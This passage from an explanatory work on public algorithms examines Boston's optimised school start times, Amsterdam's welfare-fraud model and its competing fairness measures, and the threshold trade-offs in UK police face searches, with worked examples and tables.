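Unlike Allegheny County, Boston's school district could measure most of what it cared about. It knew how many buses it ran, how many teenagers started school before 8 a.m. and how many young children went home after 4 p.m. The difficulty was deciding how much weight to give each. In 2017 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave the district a program that could set start times for all 125 of its schools based on those weights. The district published the new times on December 7 and withdrew them on December 22.

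### The contest and the bus routes

In 2016 the district spent $120 million carrying nearly 30,000 students to about 230 schools, including private and charter schools, on 650 buses. These figures come from a two-part essay in The Regulatory Review by Ellen Goodman, who co-wrote the open-records study of algorithmic programs described earlier. A 1990 policy staggered start times at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 so that one bus could serve several schools each morning. Six to eight staff members spent about four weeks every year redrawing the routes by hand, according to Connecticut Public (2017).

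In the spring of 2017 the district held a contest instead of buying a new system in the ordinary way. It offered $15,000 in prize money for one program to draw bus routes and another to set start times. It wanted the routes to be efficient, and the start times to be "equitably and efficiently balanced", to cut transport costs and to take account of community feedback. Professor Dimitris Bertsimas and two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, won both parts. Goodman points out that the contest was entirely technical. The district did not ask for any way to explain the results to families or to let them try alternatives.

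The winning program is neither a learned model nor a set of hand-written rules like Michigan's. It is an optimisation program, which takes an objective function and a set of constraints and searches for the arrangement with the lowest total. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe how it draws routes in four steps:

1. It assigns each student to a stop within walking distance, using few stops.
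2. For each school, it connects the stops into bus trips that minimise λ × (number of trips) + (total time students spend on the bus). The weight λ sets how much a saved trip counts against longer rides. By trying several values of λ, the program produces several sets of routes for each school.
3. It picks one set for each school so that the whole district needs as few buses as possible.
4. It works out a full day's schedule for every bus.

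The constraints include a maximum ride time, the number of seats on each bus, and a suitable bus for every student in a wheelchair. Much of the gain comes from the third step. In simulated districts, the program needed 20% fewer buses when it could choose between two sets of routes for each school than when it had only one. Shorter routes may need more buses at one school, but those buses finish in time to serve another.

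The program produced routes that needed 530 buses, 18% fewer than before, which would save an estimated $10 million to $15 million a year. To keep the transition smooth, the district removed only 50 buses in the first year and saved about $5 million. The average ride stayed at around 23 minutes.

In 2023 the school district in Louisville, Kentucky, took a less cautious approach. It used AlphaRoute, a company that grew out of the Boston project, and cut its routes from 730 to 600 in a single year, also a reduction of 18%. This reportedly led to a "transportation disaster". The statistics blog post *AI bus route fail* (2023) blamed the choice of objective more than the software, since a cut of that size would make the average route over 15% longer and some routes much worse than that. An outside expert told Fortune (2023) that such programs can overlook "worst case" harms when the average looks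 satisfactory. Boston's 23 minutes is also an average, but the cap on ride times gave its students some protection.

### Start times as an optimisation problem

Start times affect how many buses a district needs. Suppose three neighbouring schools need 10 buses each. If they all open at 8:30, the district needs 30 buses, but if they open an hour apart, the same 10 buses may serve all three. The MIT team calculated that Boston could manage with 450 buses if it chose start times to save buses, 80 fewer than it would need with the best routes under the old times.

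The plan allowed ten start times, one every 15 minutes from 7:15 to 9:30, so 125 schools could combine them in 10¹²⁵ ways, too many to work out bus routes for each. The team therefore built a proxy for transport cost, based on how well each pair of schools' bus trips fits together. Two trips score −1 if a bus can start the second as soon as it finishes the first, and the score rises to 0 as the wait between them grows.

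Minimising the proxy alone left too few schools with early and late starts, which increased the number of buses. The team corrected this by adding a term that favours spreading start times across the morning. They could test the proxy by running the full routing program on a timetable and counting the buses, whereas Allegheny's developers had no comparable way to check how well their proxy measured danger to a child.

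Other goals enter the calculation in the same form. Each goal α assigns a cost c^α(S, t, S′, t′) to having school S start at time t while school S′ starts at t′. The program gives every school one start time so as to minimise

Σ η_α × c^α(S, t, S′, t′) × z(S, t, S′, t′)

The sum runs over all goals, schools and times. The variable z is 1 if the timetable contains both of those start times and 0 otherwise, and η_α is the weight the district gives goal α. The program starts with some timetable, then repeatedly finds the best times for a few schools while holding the rest fixed, until it finds no more improvements. This gives good timetables but can't guarantee the best one.

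After a consultation that began in 2016, the district settled on four goals: to have as many high school students as possible start after 8 a.m., to have as few elementary students as possible finish after 4 p.m., to give priority to schools with many special education students, and to put the money saved on buses into classrooms. It wanted to do all this equitably. The schedule also had to meet certain constraints. For example, large neighbouring high schools could not let out at the same time, because their students would crowd nearby transit stops.

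The formula could also have penalized changes to schools' existing start times, an option Bertsimas and colleagues say they explored with the district. According to The Regulatory Review, administrators told the School Committee, which governs the district, that they had considered "minimizing overall change in the system" but had prioritized the other goals.

### Three ways to handle conflicting goals

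Suppose, for example, that a made-up district has three possible timetables and two goals. It wants to spend less on buses and to avoid moving students' start times by more than an hour.

| Timetable | Yearly bus cost | Students whose start moves by over an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | $60 million | 0 |
| B | $54 million | 4,000 |
| C | $50 million | 12,000 |

One method is to use weights. Let *w* be the amount the district would pay to spare one student such a move. The total for each timetable is its bus cost plus *w* times the number of students moved, and the district chooses the timetable with the lowest total.

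| *w* | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $60.0 million | $54.8 million | $52.4 million | C |
| $1,000 | $60.0 million | $58.0 million | $62.0 million | B |
| $2,000 | $60.0 million | $62.0 million | $74.0 million | A |

C saves $4 million compared with B but moves 8,000 more students, so it is the better choice only if *w* is below $500. B saves $6 million compared with A but moves 4,000 students, so it is better than A only if *w* is below $1,500. A district that leaves disruption out of its formula is in effect setting *w* to zero, and will get C.

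Another method is to turn every goal but one into a constraint. If the district lets at most 5,000 students face a large change and then minimises cost, it gets B. *Rural School Bus Routing and Scheduling* (2025) takes this approach with different goals, fixing the number of buses and then minimising students' total travel time. A cap is easier to explain to parents than a weight, but it can be expensive. Lowering the cap from 5,000 students to 2,000 would leave only A and add $6 million a year.

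The district can also put off choosing and look at the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. A, B and C are all on the frontier. A timetable that cost $56 million and moved 5,000 students would not be, because B costs less and moves fewer students. The frontier can include options that would never be selected by weighting the goals. Suppose timetable D costs $57 million and moves 3,000 students. B has a lower total than D whenever *w* is below $3,000, and A has a lower total than D whenever *w* is above $1,000, so D never has the lowest total. But D would be the cheapest option if the district capped the number of students moved at 3,000.

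Boston's officials saw a curve of this kind, plotting the number of buses against how much parents and staff liked their schools' start times. The district had asked both groups to rate times from 7:00 to 9:30, and chose to count each parent's rating twice as much as a staff member's. Bertsimas and colleagues found that even a slight improvement in the average rating could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. Opinions also varied widely within each school. At one large elementary school, every start time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it, according to slides in Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017). The district concluded that maximising the average rating made little sense and turned to its broader goals.

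That was a reasonable response to the survey, but the survey measured how people felt about each start time. A family that would be content with 7:30 in the abstract may still have arranged its work and childcare around 9:30.

### Who would have gained and lost

The School Committee unanimously approved the policy, with its list of priorities, on December 6. Families saw their schools' times the next evening. The plan would have changed the times of 105 of the 125 schools (84%). The share of high school students starting after 8 a.m. would have risen from 27% to 94%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4 p.m. would have fallen from 33% to 15%. The MIT team estimated the savings available for classrooms at up to $18 million, while The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), the second part of Goodman's essay, gives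 a figure of up to $15 million a year.

The largest changes fell on younger children. Seventeen schools, mostly elementary and K-8, would have opened at least two hours earlier, and five at least two hours later, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017). Dismissal at the Mendell Elementary School would have moved from 4:10 p.m. to 1:55 p.m. A 3:55 dismissal would have met the goal on late dismissals equally well, but none of the four goals gave the program a reason to choose it over 1:55. WBUR suggested that the search for savings on buses may have pushed some schools into much earlier slots. The team could have added a constraint against extremely early dismissals.

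The Henderson School in Dorchester takes students from kindergarten to twelfth grade and teaches those with special medical and behavioural needs alongside other students. Two of the district's goals therefore seemed to favour a later start, but the plan moved the school's start from 8:30 to 7:15. One father told WBUR that his three-year-old daughter, who had a feeding tube and travelled with a nurse, already needed almost two hours to get out of the house. The MIT team had made the special education priority a weighted goal rather than a constraint, so the program could sacrifice it for gains on other goals.

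Earlier dismissals would also have moved some costs from the district to parents. At another elementary school, the Manning, after-school care cost $325 a month per child, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). That comes to $3,250 over a ten-month school year, so full-time care for about 4,600 more children would have cost parents as much as the district's $15 million saving. The comparison is rough because some families already paid for care and others would have needed less of it. The transport term in the objective function counted only the district's spending on buses, so a plan could appear cheaper even if it only shifted costs to parents.

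The effect on equity depended on what people measured. The old times favoured richer areas, where elementary schools tended to start later, and disadvantaged high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30. Goodman reports that under the plan about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., the most popular slot. Under the old times, white students had the largest share in that slot, at 39%. *BPS’s Office of Equity statement on start times*, by the parents' group QUEST, read the district's analysis as showing that every racial group would lose starts between 8 and 9. The two accounts may be counting different students. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the Boston NAACP and its allies looked only at elementary students and said that more than two-thirds of those who were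 Black or Latino would start before 8 or after 9.

The civil rights groups' main objection was to the definition of equity. Parents of colour were more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours, they argued, so an equal spread of changes would hurt those families more. The MIT paper represents equity as the squared difference between two groups' average costs:

(average cost for group 1 − average cost for group 2)²

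This measure is zero whenever the two groups' averages match, even if both groups are badly off. It can reflect unequal hardship only if its inputs do. For example, a 1:55 dismissal would have to count as worse for a school whose parents can't leave work than for one whose parents can.

### Why the plan failed

More than 8,000 people signed an online petition against the plan, and about 80 testified against it. Superintendent Tommy Chang paused the new times, then withdrew them. In his letter, which appears in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that the changes had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

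The district kept the new bus routes, which had saved millions of dollars without lengthening the average ride or changing school start times. It used the routing program again the following year, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. The district had deliberately stopped short of the full cut of 120 buses, while the start-time plan had no similar limit on how much could change at once.

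Chang's letter supports the view that the objective function was missing a goal. District administrators had considered minimising change, but told the School Committee that they had ranked it below other goals. By saying so in public, they partly did what the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence later advised. But they underestimated how much disruption mattered to families. Goodman suggests that a new run with more weight on stability might have won more support, though she adds that it would have meant less equity because the existing times were unequal. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, instead wanted a constraint that no school's start time should move by more than an hour from one year to the next. Under that rule, a school that opened at 9:30 would have needed at least two more years to reach 7:15.

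Other critics objected to how the district had chosen its priorities. Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts wrote in the Boston Globe that people should not blame the algorithm for doing what officials had asked. According to the district's slides, its consultation reached about 20,000 people, including 6,365 parents who answered the survey. But response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students, and families discussed general aims without seeing how those aims would affect their own school. A parent could agree that teenagers need more sleep and that buses cost too much without agreeing to a 7:15 start for a five-year-old. The start times depended on how much weight each aim received, and parents had no chance to discuss those weights with a timetable to look at.

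Ito later changed his mind. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he describes meeting the MIT team, who showed him a photograph of the protesting parents. Nearly all of them were white, in a school system where white families made up about 15%. He came to see the plan as fair and believed privileged families had defeated it. He thought people who understood its aims would have agreed it was better on the whole. Bertsimas and colleagues similarly argue that an algorithm lets leaders decide by "an objective standard agreed upon by the community" rather than by the whims of special interests. They note that when a district changes times piecemeal, the most vocal and best-connected schools may benefit most.

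This defence has considerable merit. The old timetable also harmed people, including the nearly three-quarters of high school students who started before 8, and withdrawing the plan left their schedules unchanged. Those who stood to gain from the plan had less reason to protest than a parent who had just lost two hours of childcare. The old times also implied a set of weights on cost, sleep and equity, but nobody had chosen those weights recently or had to defend them at a meeting.

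But a photograph of one protest is poor evidence of who opposed the plan. Parents and teachers in Dorchester and Mattapan also objected, as did the NAACP. After the pause, the civil rights groups still supported later high school starts, but they asked for less disruption and a fuller assessment of equity in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times*. Ito's claim that the plan was better on the whole also rests on a list of the things it was designed to improve, which doesn't include disruption. The dispute was over whether the gains were worth the disruption, and the optimisation couldn't settle it because the district had given disruption no weight.

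Delarue later worked on school start times in San Francisco, where the disruption was easier to manage. The district's chief of operations contacted him in December 2020, according to Darden Ideas to Action. A California law required new start times by the fall of 2022, and the city's students were already learning from home because of the pandemic.

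## Amsterdam: setting fairness goals for a welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam made fairness a condition of using its welfare-fraud model at all, whereas Boston treated equity as one goal among several. Amsterdam also chose a specific formula to measure fairness. City staff built most of the model between 2019 and 2023, and the city abandoned it after a trial on nearly 1,600 real applications. The city was this careful partly because of what had happened in Rotterdam.

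### Rotterdam's risk scores

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. In 2017 it began using a machine-learning model to help decide whose benefits to re-examine. The city first built the model with the consulting firm Accenture, then took over development in 2018. Officials ranked every recipient by risk score and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a WIRED and Lighthouse story republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes investigators going through one mother's laundry, counting the toothbrushes and asking her intimate questions in front of her children.

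The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, command of Dutch and the length of a person's last relationship. Fifty-four came from caseworkers' subjective judgements. One field recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so the comment "shows no desire to achieve results" affected the score in the same way as a comment saying the opposite.

The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, about half of whom had broken the rules. The target variable did not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud, and neither did Michigan's logic trees. Only 52 of these people were under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880, yet being young raised a person's risk score more than any other factor. *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, from the trade publication Gemeente.nu, suggests that the city should have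 used data on all recipients. But the city had no outcomes for people it had never investigated, so it would first have had to check a random sample of them.

In 2021 Rotterdam's audit office, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published a report called *gekleurde technologie*. The auditors could not trace how officials had settled ethical questions about the model. They warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results, and found that the city did not check whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. Rotterdam suspended the model that year.

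The journalists later obtained the model and its training data. People who had not met a Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely as others to be ranked in the riskiest tenth, and parents were slightly more than twice as likely as non-parents. Rotterdam's own evaluation showed that the model was little more accurate than chance. The city refused to say whether investigators had found more violations in the groups that the model flagged more often. Without that information, nobody outside the city could tell how the model's mistakes were distributed across groups. Amsterdam decided to measure this for its own model.

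### What Amsterdam built

Amsterdam had previously used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. In 2019 the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

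The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. In response to a records request, it gave journalists the code, the documentation and several versions of the model. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw carried out a joint investigation. The Pulitzer Center published MIT Technology Review's article about it as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports published the technical analysis as *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

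According to its documents, the city wanted the model to send fewer applicants to investigators, and wanted a larger share of those investigations to end in rejection. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than caseworkers. In one document, the city projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and that up to 125 people would be spared debt collection, since people who receive benefits by mistake have to repay them. The city later estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

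Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of learned model that calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 counted as "investigation-worthy". According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry on Smart Check, one enforcement employee would then check whether the flag was justified, a second would investigate, and someone in another department would decide on the benefit.

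The target variable came from about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that deciding which of these cases had been worth investigating was partly subjective. Sennay Ghebreab directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, one of the groups the city says it consulted. He pointed out that the model could pick up caseworkers' past biases, the same risk that Allegheny County faced.

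The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021 and met with it twice more, but failed to persuade it. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, which it said affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that processing everyone's data to find them was therefore disproportionate. It also objected to treating age as a sign of risk. The developers removed age and some other inputs and continued the project.

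### Four measures of fairness

In May 2022 the City of Amsterdam published *The Fairness Handbook*, general guidance for its developers that includes a decision tree for choosing a fairness measure. Where a model's interventions can hurt people, as fraud investigations do, developers mainly compare false positives. The right comparison depends on whether they are most concerned about everyone in a group, only the people flagged, or only the people who should have been left alone.

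The counts below are for 100 applicants from each group, calculated from the rates that Lighthouse Reports published for the city's first model.

| Per 100 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged (true positives, TP) | 21 | 35 |
| Wrongly flagged (false positives, FP) | 14 | 18 |
| Rightly left alone (true negatives, TN) | 39 | 23 |
| Wrongly left alone (false negatives, FN) | 26 | 24 |

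These counts give four different comparisons of the same model:

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (equal under "statistical parity") | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures, but Dutch applicants had a higher false discovery rate (100% minus precision), meaning that a larger share of the flags on them were mistaken.

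Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share across groups because investigations hurt people who have done nothing wrong, and officials wanted needless investigations to burden each group equally. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

That is a defensible choice, but it can leave innocent people in different groups with different risks of being flagged. The *base rate* is the share of a group that warrants investigation, about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

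These base rates also depend on labels that the city didn't fully trust. If past staff had been too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of the 35 true positives would actually be false positives, and every measure except the share flagged would be wrong. According to the handbook, developers who distrust their labels should consider *counterfactual fairness*, which means estimating whether the model would have treated a person differently if, say, her age had been different. But that requires agreement about what causes what, which is hard to reach, according to the handbook.

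### Why the measures conflict

An invented example shows why a model usually can't satisfy every fairness measure. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, but 100 applications deserve investigation in A and 200 in B. The table compares one result for A with three possible results for B.

| | A | B, first version | B, second version | B, third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 60 | 120 | 120 | 60 |
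| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| False discovery rate | 50% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| False positive share | 6% | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Share flagged | 12% | 24% | 18% | 12% |

In the first version, a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the model catches the same share of bad applications in each, but an innocent person in B is more than twice as likely to be investigated. The second version meets Amsterdam's goal, but its flags are less reliable in A than in B. The third also equalises the share flagged and the reliability of a flag, but it misses 70% of the bad applications in B, compared with 40% in A. The false positive rates differ between the groups in all three versions.

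The general rule follows from the definitions. Write *b* for the base rate. The true positives make up recall × *b* of the group. Multiplying by FDR / (1 − FDR), where FDR is the false discovery rate, gives the false positives, and dividing those by the innocent share of the group, 1 − *b*, gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = *b* / (1 − *b*) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × recall

If two groups have the same recall and the same false discovery rate but different values of *b*, their false positive rates must differ. The exceptions are trivial or unattainable, such as a model that never flags an innocent person.

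Better predictions can improve several fairness measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in writing that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. A perfect model would flag 100 people in A and 200 in B, all correctly. Compared with the first version, it would close the gap in false positive rates, narrow the gap in the share flagged from 12 points to 10, and keep the false discovery rates equal. A city with an imperfect model still has to decide which gaps it can accept.

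### Bias in the first model, and the correction

The city first tested Smart Check on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff re-investigated the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

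The team ran the same analysis on the caseworkers, which few agencies do before they adopt a model. The caseworkers' errors showed the opposite pattern, affecting women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, though, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To correct it, the team reweighted the training data, which changes how much each past case counts while the model learns. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants in the data were investigation-worthy, and 60 of 100 non-Western ones. The team could count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83. Among applicants who had nothing to investigate, it would count each Western applicant as 0.83 cases and each non-Western applicant as 1.25. Half of each group would then appear investigation-worthy, and the model would have less reason to treat inputs associated with nationality as warning signs.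 Amsterdam's actual weights were higher and lower for the same groups as in this example.

The correction succeeded on the city's chosen measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model also seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look.

The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially, as did the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. The team had also not tried to correct the bias against men. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned in a letter that a model could be fair to migrants on average but unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. A city can test a few such combinations,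 but each further division leaves fewer people to compare.

These findings are based on totals that the city calculated for the journalists, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its bias report, though the overall pattern was the same.

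### The live pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, though accounts disagree on the exact months. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The model flagged more people than the old process had, although the main aim was to flag fewer. Its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the same pattern the caseworkers had shown.

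The threshold probably explains much of the extra flagging. More than half of the cases in the training data were investigation-worthy, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. In evenly split data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. If only 7% of applications deserve investigation, those odds must be multiplied by 7/93, which gives about 0.096, or a probability of roughly 9%. By the earlier threshold formula, investigating at 9% makes sense only if a missed case does about ten times as much harm as a needless investigation, whereas 0.56 taken at face value implies that the needless investigation is slightly worse. This rough calculation assumes that the scores were accurate on the training data and that only the mix of cases changed. But it shows how a city that set out to protect innocent applicants could have ended up with a threshold that gave far more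 weight to catching missed cases.

Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 mistakes instead of 80. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be much less likely to arise by chance.

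The comparison with caseworkers is the weakest part of the evidence. The MIT Technology Review article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two for bias. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account: the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account deserves more weight on performance because it is more detailed and draws on counts from the pilot. With 1,600 applications, "inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias results.

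### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and the city had not shown enough benefit to justify it. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed in April 2024. Groot Wassink said afterwards that he would have found it very difficult to defend a pilot that showed "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate.

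The city had in effect made discrimination a disallowed outcome and then asked for certainty that it was absent, which no pilot could provide. A test can show that a gap between groups is probably smaller than some limit, but somebody has to choose the limit, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Amsterdam did. The city had been precise about which measure of fairness it wanted, but much less precise about how large a gap it would tolerate or for which groups the model had to pass.

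The process arguably succeeded, because the city tested the model, published what it was doing, found that the model fell short and dropped it before it affected many people. Michigan, by comparison, kept its fraud rules running for almost two years. But members of Amsterdam's city council heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of work, and had no vote on whether to hold the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, thought that the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when the city may profile its residents at all. The Participation Council had raised those questions a year earlier.

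De Koning and some colleagues thought the city should give the model another 12 months. Their case was reasonable because the threshold was fixable and the evidence of bias was thin. The city would have needed about 3,200 men and 3,200 women, four times the size of the pilot, to detect a 22% difference reliably at the error rate supposed above. Another year might have supplied most of them. A better model might well have passed the city's test, but it would still have had unequal results on some other measure, so the alderman would have had to defend the choice of measure in public. During that year, applicants would have faced investigations because of a model that was doing no better than the staff it was meant to replace.

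Passing the test would not have resolved the objections of de Zwart and the Participation Council. De Zwart doubts that a city may legitimately judge people by patterns in other people's past behaviour, and calls Smart Check a technological solution to the wrong problem. He would prefer an algorithm that looked for people who are entitled to welfare and don't apply. A false positive would then lead to an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator. However, his proposal would not replace fraud checks, and as long as the city makes them, someone has to choose whom to check.

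When the pilot ended, that job went back to the caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that ending the pilot meant returning to a process with its own biases. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and said the council had always maintained this. According to the Pulitzer Center article, Amsterdam had promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times.

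## UK police: choosing the match threshold for face searches

UK police leaders argued directly about a match threshold, whereas the public argument over Amsterdam's pilot was mostly about other things, even though its threshold probably caused much of the extra flagging. In September 2024, the police leaders learned that their software for searching custody photographs produced more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They kept the same software but raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then lowered it the next month because forces complained of losing leads.

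### What a search returns

UK police forces share intelligence through the Police National Database, which includes about 19 million custody photographs, taken when police detain someone at a station. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, bought the face-matching software, a learned model, from the company Cognitec. Forces run about 25,000 face searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software.

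An officer starts with a "probe" image of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell. The software scores how closely each custody photograph resembles it. The maximum number of candidates and the operating threshold then determine what the officer sees. A trained operator compares the faces by eye. If she confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and should find other evidence before acting on it.

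If the person has never been in custody, the search should return nothing. Without a threshold, the software returns the most similar faces it has, all of them wrong. A high threshold removes those faces, but it can also remove the right one if the probe is blurred or the custody photograph is old. Here, a false positive means the search returns somebody when the person is not in the database, and a false negative means it leaves out a person who is.

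### The laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, in the winter of 2023. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method. The probes, the photographs of people to search for, included posed custody-style portraits, smartphone and camera pictures, and selfies of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76 from acting agencies and the police cadets. The gallery, the set of photographs to search, held about 180,000 images, mostly real custody photographs. It was split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people.

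The researchers ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own photograph in the gallery and 3,914 without it. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches, so the remaining task was to choose a threshold that would keep it from returning a face when the person was absent from the gallery.

This table gives the false positive rate at five thresholds, in the searches where the volunteer was not in the gallery:

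| Person in the probe | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Women | 41.7% | 18.7% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Men | 23.2% | 7.3% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| White | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
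| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aged 12–20 | 33.8% | 13.5% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Aged 21–29 | 44.5% | 20.0% | 5.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Aged 30–41 | 36.9% | 15.2% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aged 42–76 | 15.7% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rows describe the person in the probe image, but a false match harms the person whose custody photograph the search wrongly returns. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, so a search for an unknown Black woman mainly puts other Black women at risk of being wrongly matched.

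News coverage focused on the figures at a threshold of 0.80, where the rate of false matches for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women. The gap is well beyond what chance would explain, but the exact multiple is unreliable. White volunteers accounted for about 1,600 of these searches, and 0.04% of 1,600 is less than one, so their 0.04% rate probably comes from a single false match.

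The multiple is also a poor guide to which threshold is fairer. At 0.70, the rate for Black women was less than five times the rate for white women, but the difference between the rates was 57 percentage points, up from about 10 at the higher threshold. A report that gave only the multiple would make the lower threshold look fairer.

Raising the threshold has its own cost, which is missed matches:

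| Person in the probe | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| Asian | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Black | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 13.1% |
| White | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 3.1% | 8.7% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches for any group, which closed the earlier gap in false matches, but it now missed Black volunteers about six times as often as Asian ones. This new gap matters less to people in the database, since a missed match doesn't make anyone a suspect. It matters more to victims whose attackers the police fail to identify, and to families whose missing relatives the police are trying to find with the same kind of search.

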